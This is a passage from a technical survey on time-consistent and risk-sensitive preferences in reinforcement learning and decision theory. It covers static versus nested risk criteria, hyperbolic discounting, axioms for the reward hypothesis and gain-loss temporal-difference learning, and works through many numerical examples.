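Under this defence, the agent can no longer solve a problem by starting with the last decision and working backwards, because the best last decision depends on what else might have happened. It is also unclear where the original gamble begins. The draw may have followed other draws, and an agent that counted those too might choose differently today.

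A critic might reply that Machina has only changed the description of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that most contemporary authors let a consequence include any fact that matters to the decision maker. If "3,000 after escaping a 75 per cent risk of nothing" is a different consequence from "3,000", Machina's agent may satisfy consequentialism after all. But if the description can include every past risk, consequentialism rules out very little. The disagreement is then about which facts about the past an agent may reasonably care about.

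### Three ways to avoid reversals

An agent can commit itself to its first plan, foresee its later choices, or have recursive preferences from the start. To compare these, suppose that before the draw the agent can take a sure 950 and skip the game:

| Agent | Value of planning to gamble | Value of planning to take 3,000 | Takes the 950? | Choice after surviving the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1,040 | 870 | no | takes 3,000 |
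| Committed | 1,040 | 870 | no | gambles |
| Sophisticated | 1,040, but it would not follow through | 870 | yes | would take 3,000 |
| Recursive | 696 | 870 | yes | would take 3,000 |

The naive agent refuses 950 because it expects to gamble, and is left with a prospect it valued at 870. The committed agent, whether Machina's or one with a binding contract, avoids this by sticking to the plan. The sophisticated agent knows it would switch, so it takes the 950. It would pay up to 90 for a way to bind itself. Chew and Epstein (1990) argue that behaviour can be consistent over time in this way even if the preferences behind it are not.

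The recursive agent does not need a binding contract. Using an approach Segal advocated, it first replaces the second-stage gamble with its certainty equivalent of 2,400 and then applies the weight of 0.29 for the draw, which gives 696. It values the same overall chance of 4,000 at 1,040 when there is only one stage, so it violates reduction. Similarly, Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to ignore whatever the options have in common, such as a shared first draw, and so choose differently when the same problem is presented in another form.

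Epstein finds reduction hard to give up when all the stages happen within a few minutes, although some people may like or dislike drawn-out gambling. He finds none of the three approaches clearly best for such short decisions. For choices spread over real time, he considers recursive preferences by far the most productive approach. Sophisticated planning had yielded no interesting new predictions about consumption or asset returns.

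### Static and nested criteria

Designers of risk-averse learning systems face the same choice in another form. They can apply a certainty equivalent μ once, to the total discounted reward, or apply it again at every step:

$$\text{static: } \ \mu\Big(\sum_{t}\beta^t r_t\Big), \qquad\qquad \text{nested: } \ V_t = r_t+\beta\,\mu(V_{t+1})$$

The static and nested values can differ greatly. Suppose two fair coins each pay 0 or 1, with no discounting, and μ is the average of the worst half of outcomes (conditional value at risk with τ = 0.5). The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Its worst half consists of the zeros and half of the ones, so the static value is 0.5. The nested agent values each coin separately at 0, so its total is 0. With ten coins, the static value is about 3.8 and the nested value is still 0.

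The static value is easy to interpret as the average total in the worst half of all possible runs. The nested value measures how good the future is for an agent that applies the same caution afresh at each step. This caution compounds, and the resulting value does not describe any such group of runs. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also find the static version somewhat easier to interpret. They state that the two versions are equivalent without discounting, which is true for the exponential form, but the coins are a counterexample for conditional value at risk.

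On the other hand, a static criterion can produce plans that the agent later abandons. Suppose that after the first coin the agent can swap the second for a sure 0.4. Its best plan is to keep the second coin if the first pays 0. Those runs make up the worst half, and within that half the agent cares only about the average, which is 0.5 with the coin and 0.4 without it. But if the first coin pays 0 and the agent recalculates, the worst half of the second coin is 0, so it takes the 0.4. A nested agent would have planned to take the 0.4 from the start.

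### Adding accumulated reward to the state

An agent with a static criterion can follow its original plan if it keeps track of what it has earned. One such criterion, the optimised certainty equivalent, is the value of the best split of the total between a sure amount η and the remainder, which the agent evaluates with a concave function φ. Once η is fixed, the agent maximises the expected value of φ(total − η). This is an expected utility problem, but the best action may depend on the total so far as well as on the current state x.

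Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz therefore enlarge the state to (x, y, z), where y is the discounted reward so far minus η and z is the discount weight on the next reward. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V(x,y,z)=\max_a \sum_{x'} V\big(x',\;y+z\,r(x,a),\;\beta z\big)\,P(x,a,x')$$

The agent starts with y = −η and z = 1. Solving the problem for different values of η and keeping the best solution gives the optimal policy.

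In the coin example, the best η is 1, and φ doubles any shortfall below zero and ignores any surplus. If the first coin pays 0, y is −1. Keeping the second coin then brings y to −1 or 0 with equal chances, for an average φ of −1, while taking the sure 0.4 brings y to −0.6, for a φ of −1.2. The agent therefore keeps the coin, as planned. If the first coin pays 1, y is 0, so the agent can no longer fall short and is indifferent between the second coin and the sure 0.4.

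The number η plays a role similar to that of the unrealised alternatives in Machina's defence, because its best value depends on the whole original gamble and the agent keeps using that value after parts of the gamble are over. The method does not cover every agent, because an optimised certainty equivalent never exceeds the mean. The agent with distorted probabilities valued a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 at 1,040, above the mean of 800.

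The extra state variables determine which objectives a learned agent can satisfy. A policy whose only input is x must choose the same way at a given x, whatever rewards came before. If the best choice depends on those rewards, more training cannot make up for the missing information.

### Risk aversion that fades with the date

With the exponential form, the past drops out of the calculation but the date does not. Let a be the coefficient of risk aversion and let $G_t$ be the rewards from step t onwards, discounted back to step t. An agent that applies the exponential form to its total discounted reward wants to make the following expectation as small as possible:

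$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[e^{-a\sum_k \beta^k r_k}\Big] = e^{-a\,(\text{discounted rewards before } t)}\;\mathbb{E}_t\Big[e^{-a\beta^t G_t}\Big]$$

By step t the agent can no longer change the first factor. The second is what an agent with coefficient $a\beta^t$ would minimise if it started at step t. The agent therefore becomes less risk averse as time passes. With β = 0.9, a coefficient of 0.5 falls to about 0.06 after 20 steps. The nested version uses a at every step, so its risk aversion does not decline.

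Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate the difference with an example from Jaquette. Every second period, an agent chooses between a risky action, which pays nothing now and either 0 or 8 next period with equal chances, and a safer one, which pays 1 now and has a 10 per cent chance of paying 8 next period. With β = ½, the 8 is worth 4 when the agent chooses. The risky action is worth 2 on average and the safer one 1.4, so a risk-neutral agent always takes the risky action.

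With a = 1, the nested agent always takes the safer action, while the static agent takes it only once, at date 0. The static agent's certainty equivalents at that date are 0.68 for the risky action and 1.10 for the safer one. By date 2 its coefficient has fallen to ¼ and the certainty equivalents are 1.52 and 1.26, so it takes the risky action from then on. Its situation at date 2 is the same as at date 0, so a policy that ignores the date cannot reproduce this behaviour. If the agent restarted its calculation at date 2 with a coefficient of 1, it would abandon its plan and take the safer action again.

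Whether the fading is a defect depends on what the designer wants. If the designer cares about the total in today's units, late gambles are small and deserve little caution. The static agent is also indifferent to early news, because its objective depends only on the distribution of the total. But a designer who wants an agent to stay equally cautious for as long as it operates needs the nested form. Fading also makes risk aversion harder to infer from behaviour, since someone who watched the static agent only at step 20 would greatly underestimate the risk aversion in its objective.

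Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove that this drift towards risk neutrality happens for a wide range of smooth utility functions. With bounded rewards, discounting eventually makes the remaining gamble so small that the utility curve is almost straight over its range. For the exponential form, they also prove that switching to a risk-neutral policy at step T loses at most $a\Delta^2D^2/8$, where Δ is the range of possible rewards and D is the sum of the discount weights from T onwards. With a = 1, β = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.18 for a switch at step 20 and 0.003 at step 40.

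### Hyperbolic discounting

Plans can also unravel without any risk. Suppose someone prefers 1 today to 1.1 tomorrow, but prefers 1.1 in 366 days to 1 in 365 days. A constant discount factor cannot produce both preferences, because it gives the later payment the same relative weight β in each case. Hyperbolic discounting can. It gives a reward t periods away the weight

$$d_t=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

With k = 1, tomorrow's 1.1 is worth only 0.55 today. At the distant dates, the weights are 1/366 and 1/367, so the 1.1 is worth more than the 1. The discount factor for one more period of delay, $d_{t+1}/d_t$, rises from 1/2 for an immediate reward to 10/11 for a reward nine periods away.

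The agent's choice on day 365 depends on how it counts time. If it resets its clock every morning, the 1 is now immediate and the agent takes it, against its earlier plan. If it keeps counting from day 0, it waits for the 1.1. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl's *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* describes a situation in which continuing to count makes sense. Suppose rewards may vanish at a constant rate that the agent does not know. Each day they survive is evidence that the rate is low. For one starting belief about the rate, the chance that a reward survives to date t is 1/(1 + t). The expected risk of losing it then falls from 1 per day at the start to 1/366 per day on day 365, which gives the agent good reason to wait.

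In either case, an agent that sticks to its original hyperbolic objective needs a policy that depends on the date. It may have to take the 1 on day 0 and refuse it on day 365, even if everything else about its situation is the same. Its value function needs the date too:

$$Q_t(x,a)=r(x,a)+\frac{d_{t+1}}{d_t}\sum_{x'}\max_{a'}Q_{t+1}(x',a')\,P(x,a,x')$$

This is again the committed agent's approach. Moghimi and colleagues contrast it with work by Bayraktar and colleagues, who treat the agent's present and future selves as players in a game and look for a policy that none of them wants to change. This policy is stable, like a sophisticated agent's, but it may not be the best as seen from day 0.

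Over an infinite horizon, the one-period factor approaches 1, so updates of the value function no longer shrink errors by a fixed proportion. Schultheis and colleagues show that total value can also be infinite, for example with a reward of 1 in every period and $d_t = 1/(1+t)$. A steeper curve, such as $(1+t)^{-b}$ with $b > 1$, makes the total finite. To restore the contraction as well, Moghimi and colleagues cap the one-period factor below 1, so that discounting is hyperbolic at first and exponential later.

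An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues (2019) made hyperbolic discounting practical in deep reinforcement learning. It uses the fact that 1/(1 + t) is the average of $\beta^t$ over all discount factors β between 0 and 1. The agent learns values for several discount factors at once and combines them with fixed weights. Because the weights never change, the agent treats every moment as date 0. Schultheis and colleagues object that such a policy cannot represent a preference reversal over time.

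Moghimi and colleagues correct the method by multiplying the initial weight on each discount factor β by $\beta^t$ at date t and rescaling the weights to sum to one. An agent that starts with equal weights on 0.5 and 0.9 puts 99.7 per cent of the weight on 0.9 after ten steps.

### Combining general discounting with risk aversion

The same study combines hyperbolic and other discount functions with optimised certainty equivalents of the total reward. Its agents keep a stock C, which records past rewards in units of the current date:

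$$C_{t+1}=\frac{d_t}{d_{t+1}}\,(C_t+r_t),\qquad\qquad C_0+\sum_k d_k r_k = d_t\,(C_t+G_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is future reward, discounted back to date $t$. The method works because the second equation lets the agent reconstruct the total at any date from the stock, the date and its estimate of $G_t$. If the last period is known, the agent can then solve the problem backwards. The agent learns the whole distribution of $G_t$, not only its mean, because it needs the distribution to calculate risk.

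A small example shows how much the two choices matter together. An agent starts in the corner of a grid and can move only up or right. It can end its walk at any of six cells on the diagonal, and Moghimi and colleagues calculated the best choice under six criteria. All prizes with two amounts are even chances, and the risk-averse agents use the exponential form:

| Attitude to risk | Exponential discounting, β = 0.8 | Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 |
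|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| a = 0.5 | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| a = 1.5 | a sure 20, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

The six criteria select six different cells. Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent stop earlier but both risk-averse agents go further. It discounts more steeply than a factor of 0.8 over the first three periods of delay and less steeply after that. The risk-neutral agent therefore takes the nearby gamble, while the risk-averse agents, who avoid gambles that may pay nothing, have less reason to settle for a middling prize on the way to a better one.

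The result also depends on using a static criterion. A nested agent would take the certainty equivalent of the full prize before discounting it, so distant gambles would look riskier. With the same payoffs, both risk-averse agents would choose the sure 20 under exponential discounting and the 40 or 30 under hyperbolic discounting, and only four of the six cells would appear in the table.

These are exact calculations, without learning, for payoffs chosen to separate the criteria. In another example, agents learned to invest money and decide when to spend it on two goals, one costing 100 halfway through and one costing 150 at the end. When the later goal was worth twice as much as the earlier one, agents with hyperbolic discounting were considerably more likely to buy the earlier goal than agents with exponential discounting. Strong risk aversion reduced this difference because strongly risk-averse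 agents bought the first goal they could afford under either kind of discounting.

Moghimi and colleagues also tested the corrected weights on 50 Atari games, a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. They trained their time-consistent agent and a fixed-weight version for 40 million frames each, with the same hyperbolic discounting. The time-consistent agent did better in 39 games. The mean improvement was 39.89 per cent and the median was 18.14 per cent, so large gains in some games pull up the mean. A fixed-weight agent given the same information about the date still did considerably worse, so that information alone doesn't explain the gain.

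The experiment used only three training runs per game and a fifth of the usual training time. The gains are evidence that an agent with a hyperbolic objective learns better when its policy can change with the date, as the theory requires. They do not show whether hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential discounting, because both agents discounted hyperbolically.

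## Axioms for maximising a discounted sum of rewards

Epstein-Zin agents, hyperbolic discounters and agents that guard against the worst half of outcomes all pursue something other than an expected discounted sum of rewards. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that designers don't need such agents. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Several researchers have tried to establish which preferences the hypothesis covers. They start from axioms of rational choice and add conditions on preferences over sequences until those preferences can be represented by a reward and a discount factor.

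### From rankings of histories to rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a transition is one observation with the action that follows it. The ranking has to satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory:

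- Completeness: given any two distributions, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same C in the same proportion never changes which of them ranks higher.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

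It follows that each history h has a utility u(h), and the agent ranks distributions by their average utility. If we define the reward for a transition as the resulting change in u, the rewards along a history add up to its utility. But this reward can depend on everything that happened earlier, so computing it may require remembering the whole history. Reinforcement learning normally uses rewards that depend only on the latest step.

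Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, close this gap with an axiom called memorylessness. An agent that has reached a given state must rank its possible futures in the same way whatever path led there. Now put the same transition t in front of every future. The ranking of futures does not change, so u(t·h) and u(h) are both expected utility functions for one ranking, and two such functions can differ only in their zero point and scale. If the empty history has utility zero, then

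$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$$

for some reward r(t) and some positive multiplier m(t). The multiplier acts as a discount factor, but it can vary from one transition to the next and can exceed 1. To get a plain sum, with m(t) = 1 throughout, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. One of its consequences is that an agent can optimise each undecided part of a history separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed.

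### Shifting outcomes in time

Bowling and colleagues use a condition that mentions the discount factor explicitly. They call it temporal γ-indifference, and their γ is the discount factor, written β(t) here because it may depend on the transition. For any distributions A and B and any transition t, the agent must be indifferent between two mixtures:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\beta(t)}\,(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\beta(t)}{1+\beta(t)}\,B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\beta(t)}\,(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\beta(t)}{1+\beta(t)}\,A$$

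Suppose t is a day's wait that brings no reward, and β(t) = ½. The left side is a two-thirds chance of A after the wait and a one-third chance of B immediately. The right side swaps A and B. If A has a utility of 100 and B has 40, the left side is worth ⅔ × 50 + ⅓ × 40 = 46.7, and the right side is worth ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 100, which is also 46.7. Waiting halves A's advantage over B, and the unequal chances exactly offset this. With β(t) = 1, the chances are equal, and the agent is indifferent to which one it waits for.

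Taking B to be the empty history and computing the utility of both sides gives

$$u(t\cdot A) = u(t) + \beta(t)\,u(A)$$

so u(t) is the reward for the transition. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies the four axioms and this condition if and only if it has such a representation, with a reward that depends only on the latest transition and a discount factor between 0 and 1. The representation covers the whole ranking, including comparisons between two bad policies. For tasks without an end, one policy counts as better than another if, from some length onwards, the agent always prefers the histories it produces. The rewards are unique up to a change of scale, but their zero point is fixed because histories differ in length.

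The theorem gives a constant discount factor only if the condition holds with the same β for every transition, which is a further assumption about preferences. Bowling and colleagues allow the ranking to belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue it, so the theorem does not describe what an agent learns.

### The cliff example

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple set of preferences that no fixed discount factor fits. An agent walks for ever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can drop down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the high path 50, and staying on the middle path 0. The agent can also wait a while and then head down to the low path:

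| Steps before heading down | Starting on the high path | Starting on the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 61.25 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| never heads down | 50 | 0 |

The first step of waiting lowers the value of either path by 10. With a fixed β, each further step would lower it by β times as much as the step before, so never heading down would lower the value of both paths by 10/(1 − β) in total. The middle path would then be worth 10 more than the high path for any β, when it should be worth 50 less. At β = 0.9, the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30.

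The numbers fit if the discount factor depends on the state and action. Each step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and each step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875. The factor for every other step is 0.9. The loss from waiting shrinks quickly on the high path (10, 5, 2.5) and slowly on the middle one (10, 8.75, 7.7).

Pitis argues that such preferences are rational because they satisfy seven axioms. The agent ranks prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Four of the axioms are those of expected utility, in a slightly different form. The others are that the agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour from a given state, that its ranking of later plans stays the same before and after it takes an action, and that changes to a policy in the very distant future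 hardly matter. From these axioms Pitis derives

$$U(s,a\Pi) = r(s,a)+\beta(s,a)\sum_{s'}U(s',\Pi)\,P(s,a,s')$$

where aΠ means taking action a and then following policy Π.

Here β(s, a) can be greater than 1. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half of the time, and the discount factor for trying is 1.2. If it heads down immediately after a slip, its utility U satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(½U + ½ × 80), so U = 182.5. The utility is finite because the agent is unlikely to stay on the high path for long. Earlier derivations by Meyer and by Epstein ruled out factors above 1 by assuming that every conceivable sequence has a bounded utility. Pitis replies that some sequences cannot happen, and that a chess program doesn't need preferences about a game in which the same pawn makes the same opening move for ever.

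A fixed discount factor can still reproduce the optimal policy. Let U* be the utility of that policy. For any β below 1, Pitis sets the reward to U*(s, a) minus β times the expected U* of the next state, and proves that the optimal policy and its values stay the same. But this reward may mislead an agent that has not found the optimal policy. Suppose the walker is on the high path and has not discovered the low one, so it compares staying there with dropping to the middle path and remaining on it. With the state-dependent factors, staying is worth 50 and dropping is worth −2. With a fixed β of 0.9, staying is worth −30 and dropping is worth −20, so the walker drops down. Since training often stops short of the optimum, two rewards with the same optimal policy are not interchangeable for a learned agent.

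### Premises that recursive models reject

A distribution over histories gives the probability of each history but not when the agent learns which one it is in. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also treat a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery, multiplying the probabilities. These set-ups therefore assume reduction of compound lotteries and indifference to when uncertainty is resolved before stating any axioms.

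Pitis's prospects leave all uncertainty unresolved, and he compares them to the temporal lotteries of Kreps and Porteus. His proof nevertheless assumes that the agent is indifferent to when uncertainty resolves. If the agent's policy is to flip a coin tomorrow to choose between two actions, the proof treats the policy as a lottery over two prospects, as though the coin were flipped before the agent set out. This step fails for an Epstein-Zin agent with γ above ρ, which values the plan more if the flip comes first. Without the step, today's utility would still rise with the expected utility of tomorrow's prospects, as in Kreps and Porteus's formula, but the relation need not be linear.

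The models from earlier sections part with the axioms at different points:

| Model | Premises it rejects |
|---|---|
| Epstein-Zin with γ ≠ ρ, or nested risk-sensitive preferences | Indifference to timing |
| Disappointment aversion or rank-dependent weights in a recursion | Independence, and reduction of gambles that resolve in stages |
| Machina's committed agent | Independence and memorylessness |
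| Selden's model | Independence over whole paths, and time consistency |
| Exponential utility of total discounted reward | Memorylessness |

An Epstein-Zin agent with a power certainty equivalent satisfies independence for gambles that resolve at the same date. Selden's agent satisfies it for gambles over consumption at a single date, but independence of this kind is not enough for expected utility over a whole path. Rossman and Selden (1978), in *Time Preferences, Conditional Risk Preferences, and Two-Period Cardinal Utility*, show that if an agent ranks sure paths consistently and has expected utility preferences over later consumption, it must also satisfy a further axiom, coherence, for a single expected utility function to cover both periods.

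### Risk neutrality in reward and in money

An agent can be risk-neutral about reward and still be risk-averse about money, for example if its reward from an amount of money c is −1/c. The theorems allow such curved rewards because they derive the reward from the agent's preferences.

The curvature can even extend across periods. Consider an agent with an exponential utility of its total winnings S, without discounting. If a win of x comes before the rest, then

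$$1-e^{-a(x+S)} = \big(1-e^{-ax}\big)+e^{-ax}\big(1-e^{-aS}\big)$$

This is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's formula, with a reward of 1 − e^(−ax) and a multiplier of e^(−ax). At a = 0.01, winning 50 gives a reward of 0.39 and multiplies the value of everything later by 0.61. The equal chance of 50 or 150 has an expected reward of 0.585, the same as a sure 88.0. An agent that maximises the expectation of these rewards, with these multipliers, is risk averse about money. It does not discount time, although an observer who saw only the multiplier might mistake it for impatience.

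Sobel (2024) qualifies an older claim that seems to contradict this, that axioms for discounting imply risk neutrality. The claim concerns streams that can be added together, such as payments of money. If utility is linear on such streams, adding the same random payment to both sides of a comparison never changes the ranking, which is incompatible with risk aversion. For example, an agent with γ = 2 is indifferent between a sure 75 and an equal chance of 50 or 150. If we add to both a payment of 150 when the gamble pays 50, and of 50 when it pays 150, the gamble becomes a sure 200. The sure 75 becomes an equal chance of 125 or 225, which is worth only 160.7 to the agent.

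According to Sobel, utility is linear if and only if both the main axiom, decomposition, and its converse hold. Without the converse, preferences can be consistent with discounting but not risk neutral. Risk neutrality towards money therefore comes from an assumption about adding random payments, and the theorems about histories do not include this assumption.

### What a new reward or a larger state can absorb

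If a goal is just a policy, a reward function can always express it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the function can assign +1 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. This reward does not rank mistakes by severity, so they define goals as full rankings.

When preferences depend on the past, the relevant part of the past is usually added to the state, as with accumulated reward under a static criterion. In Pitis's general construction, two histories count as the same internal state if they end in the same external state and the agent ranks all future policies identically after both. This makes preferences memoryless by design, but there may be uncountably many internal states even if the environment has only a few states.

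Enlarging the state does not fix a violation of independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Its score is the mean total reward minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is three times the variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which guarantees a total of 1 and so a score of 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75.

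No reward based on the latest step alone makes this policy the only optimal one. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their timing condition and say that a larger state overcomes it. If the state records the first reward, the designer can reward the agent for choosing the opposite. This reproduces the best policy in this problem, but not the preferences behind it. The agent ranks a sure 1 above an equal chance of 1 or 2. Mixing each half and half with a sure 3 gives scores of −1 and 0.19 respectively, so the ranking reverses. No expected sum of rewards can represent both rankings, however much the state records about the past.

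A preference for early information is also hard to express in the reward. Histories contain observations, so a designer could reward the agent for seeing a coin toss early, but the reward would have to depend on the gamble that the toss settles. This is because an Epstein-Zin agent gains nothing from seeing a toss early if nothing depends on it, and gains more when more is at stake. The state would then have to include the agent's probabilities for its own future, which depend on its later choices, and the designer would need to solve much of the agent's problem to write down the reward.

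### Objections to the axioms

Completeness excludes an agent that has no view on how two outcomes compare. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable. They distinguish incomparability from indifference, which is a definite judgement that two things are equally good. Aumann developed a theory of utility without completeness in 1962, but the theorem about rewards by Bowling and colleagues relies on it.

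Continuity fails if one outcome is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study an agent that ranks any plan that risks such an outcome below every safe plan. They build on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which replaces the single utility number with a list of numbers in order of priority. Their agent first minimises the chance of disaster and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. Adding memorylessness gives the same recursion as before, except that the reward is a list and the discount factor is a matrix.

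Under strict priority, the agent would give up any amount of reward to make a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster slightly smaller. Almost every action changes that chance a little, so reward would rarely affect the agent's choices. If the designer accepts any trade-off between safety and reward, the continuity axiom applies again, and a very large penalty for disaster is enough.

One objection to independence is that a constraint on an average can violate it. Suppose a designer wants the highest expected earnings with expected damage of at most 10. Plan A earns 1 and does no damage, while plan B earns 5 but does damage of 15, so the designer prefers A. If a coin flip instead decides between carrying out the plan and doing nothing, B's expected damage falls to 7.5. Both mixtures are then acceptable, and the designer prefers the one with B because its expected earnings are higher. Constraints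 on averages are common in engineering, and a designer may see nothing wrong with this reversal.

Bowling and colleagues respond with a weaker requirement, sequential consistency, which says that what counts as good behaviour after a given history should not depend on pasts that never happened. The constrained designer violates this too. If a coin decides between plan B and doing nothing, B is acceptable before the flip, but once the coin has selected B, its expected damage is 15, above the limit. Machina rejects this requirement in his defence of non-expected utility, since his agent lets risks it has already borne affect its choices. Whether a designer should accept the requirement may depend on the purpose of the limit. A limit on average damage across a thousand robots can reasonably allow a few of them to exceed it, but a limit meant to protect the people around each robot cannot.

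Psychologists have shown many times that people often violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so human errors do not show that human goals are irrational. This defends the theorem but makes it harder to apply when researchers infer goals from behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study how to learn rewards from people's choices, and they adopt the existence of a suitable reward function as an axiom instead of deriving it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward function fitted to an agent's behaviour may describe its preferences poorly unless those preferences satisfy additivity. Pitis suggests estimating a state-dependent discount factor together with the reward, which would accommodate the walker on the cliff but not an agent that cares when it learns the outcome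 of a gamble.

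## Learning rules that converge to recursive preferences

The way an agent updates its value estimates can give it recursive preferences that no designer chose. Temporal-difference learning normally changes a state's value in proportion to the prediction error, so the value settles at an average. If the agent adjusts more for negative errors than for positive ones of the same size, the value settles below the average. Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, proves that the values then satisfy a recursion of the Epstein-Zin kind, with a certainty equivalent in place of the average.

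### Unequal reactions to gains and losses

When an agent moves from state s to state s′, its prediction error is e = R(s) + βV(s′) − V(s), where R(s) is the reward in s. A gain-loss learner passes this error through a function Φ before using it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\Phi(e)$$

In the simplest version, Φ leaves losses unchanged and multiplies gains by a number λ below 1. Beggs credits this rule to Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), who proved that it converges but did not say what economic preferences the resulting values represent. Shen and colleagues (2014) extended the proof to other functions of the error and interpreted the values using risk measures.

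There is some evidence that human brains learn this way. Since Schultz's work in the 1990s, many neuroscientists have thought that dopamine activity follows the prediction error. Beggs reports that Niv and colleagues (2012) found that the unequal rule may fit brain-scan data better than the ordinary rule. It also fit better than the ordinary rule applied to payoffs transformed by a utility curve, the usual economic account of risk aversion.

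A small example shows where the rule leads. Each period the state is good or bad with equal chances, whatever happened before. The reward is 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, β is 0.9, and gains count half as much as losses (λ = ½). The learned values are 40 for the good state and 30 for the bad one, because at those values the adjustments cancel:

| Current state | Next state | Reward plus discounted next value | Error | Error after Φ |
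|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (40) | good | 10 + 36 = 46 | +6 | +3 |
| Good (40) | bad | 10 + 27 = 37 | −3 | −3 |
| Bad (30) | good | 0 + 36 = 36 | +6 | +3 |
| Bad (30) | bad | 0 + 27 = 27 | −3 | −3 |

A risk-neutral learner, with λ = 1, arrives at 55 and 45. The gain-loss learner's values satisfy

$$V(s) = R(s) + \mu\big(\beta V(s')\big)$$

where μ is the certainty equivalent at which the expected gain-loss is zero. Here the discounted future is worth 36 or 27, and μ values that gamble at 30. This is Gul's disappointment aversion with δ = 1/λ − 1 = 1, the case that valued an equal chance of 50 or 150 at 83.3.

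The two learners treat risk differently because their updates minimise different errors, although they receive the same rewards and would both appear risk neutral from the reward function alone. The ordinary rule reduces the squared prediction error, while the gain-loss rule reduces a squared error that counts double when the outcome falls short of the prediction. Statisticians call the number that minimises this weighted error an expectile.

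The learner also comes to dislike persistent risks, as Stanca's correlation-averse agents do, although this is hard to see in the rule. If the state now stays the same with probability 0.8, the risk-neutral values move apart to 60.9 and 39.1 but still average 50. The gain-loss values become 40 and 20, and their average falls from 35 to 30.

The length of a time step also affects the values the agent learns. Suppose the agent wins 100 if two coins both land heads, and there is no discounting. If it sees both coins at once, it learns to value the gamble at 14.3. If it passes through an intermediate state after the first coin lands heads, it learns a value of 33.3 for that state and 11.1 for the start. Dividing a task into shorter steps can therefore make the same agent more cautious.

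### The convergence theorem

Beggs allows the reaction to depend separately on the outcome and on what the agent expected. His gain-loss function Ψ(x, m) compares x = βV(s′), the discounted value of the state that came up, with the reference point m = V(s) − R(s), the value that the agent had expected from the future. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- Ψ is zero when x equals m, increases with x and decreases with m.
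- The slopes of Ψ are bounded, and its slope in m also stays away from zero, so the agent always reacts to a surprise.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and under any fixed policy the agent keeps returning to every state.
- The step sizes α add up to infinity but their squares do not, as with 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.
- The certainty equivalent that Ψ defines is sub-invariant, meaning that adding a sure amount to every outcome raises it by no more than that amount.

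For any fixed policy, the estimates then converge with probability 1 to the only solution of the recursion.

The proof starts from the fact that, when steps are small, random errors average out and each estimate follows its expected change. This change is always towards the right-hand side of the recursion. V(s) rises when V(s) − R(s) is below the certainty equivalent, because expected gain-loss is then positive, and falls when V(s) − R(s) is above it. Suppose the gain-loss learner in the example starts from the risk-neutral values, 55 and 45. The right-hand side of the recursion gives 53.5 and 43.5, 1.5 lower in each state. The average error after applying Φ is −1.125, so both values drift down.

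The next step concerns the state whose estimate is furthest from its final value. In the example, both estimates are 15 too high, and one pass of the recursion would leave them 13.5 too high. Sub-invariance guarantees that each pass shrinks the largest error to at most β times its previous size. The drift therefore always reduces the largest error, until no error remains. Beggs completes the argument by showing that the estimates cannot diverge to infinity.

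Different gain-loss functions lead to different certainty equivalents. The last column gives the learned value of an equal chance of 50 or 150:

| Gain-loss function | Certainty equivalent | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| x − m | Mean | 100 |
| x − m, with gains halved | Disappointment aversion, δ = 1 | 83.3 |
| (1 − e^(−θ(x−m)))/θ, θ = 0.01 | Exponential | 88.0 |
| U(x) − U(m), with U(x) = −1/x | Power, γ = 2 | 75 |

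In the third row, for example, the errors at 88.0 are about +62 and −38, and the function turns them into +46.2 and −46.2. An exponential function breaks the bound on slopes if errors can be any size, but the bound only needs to hold within the limited range where the estimates stay.

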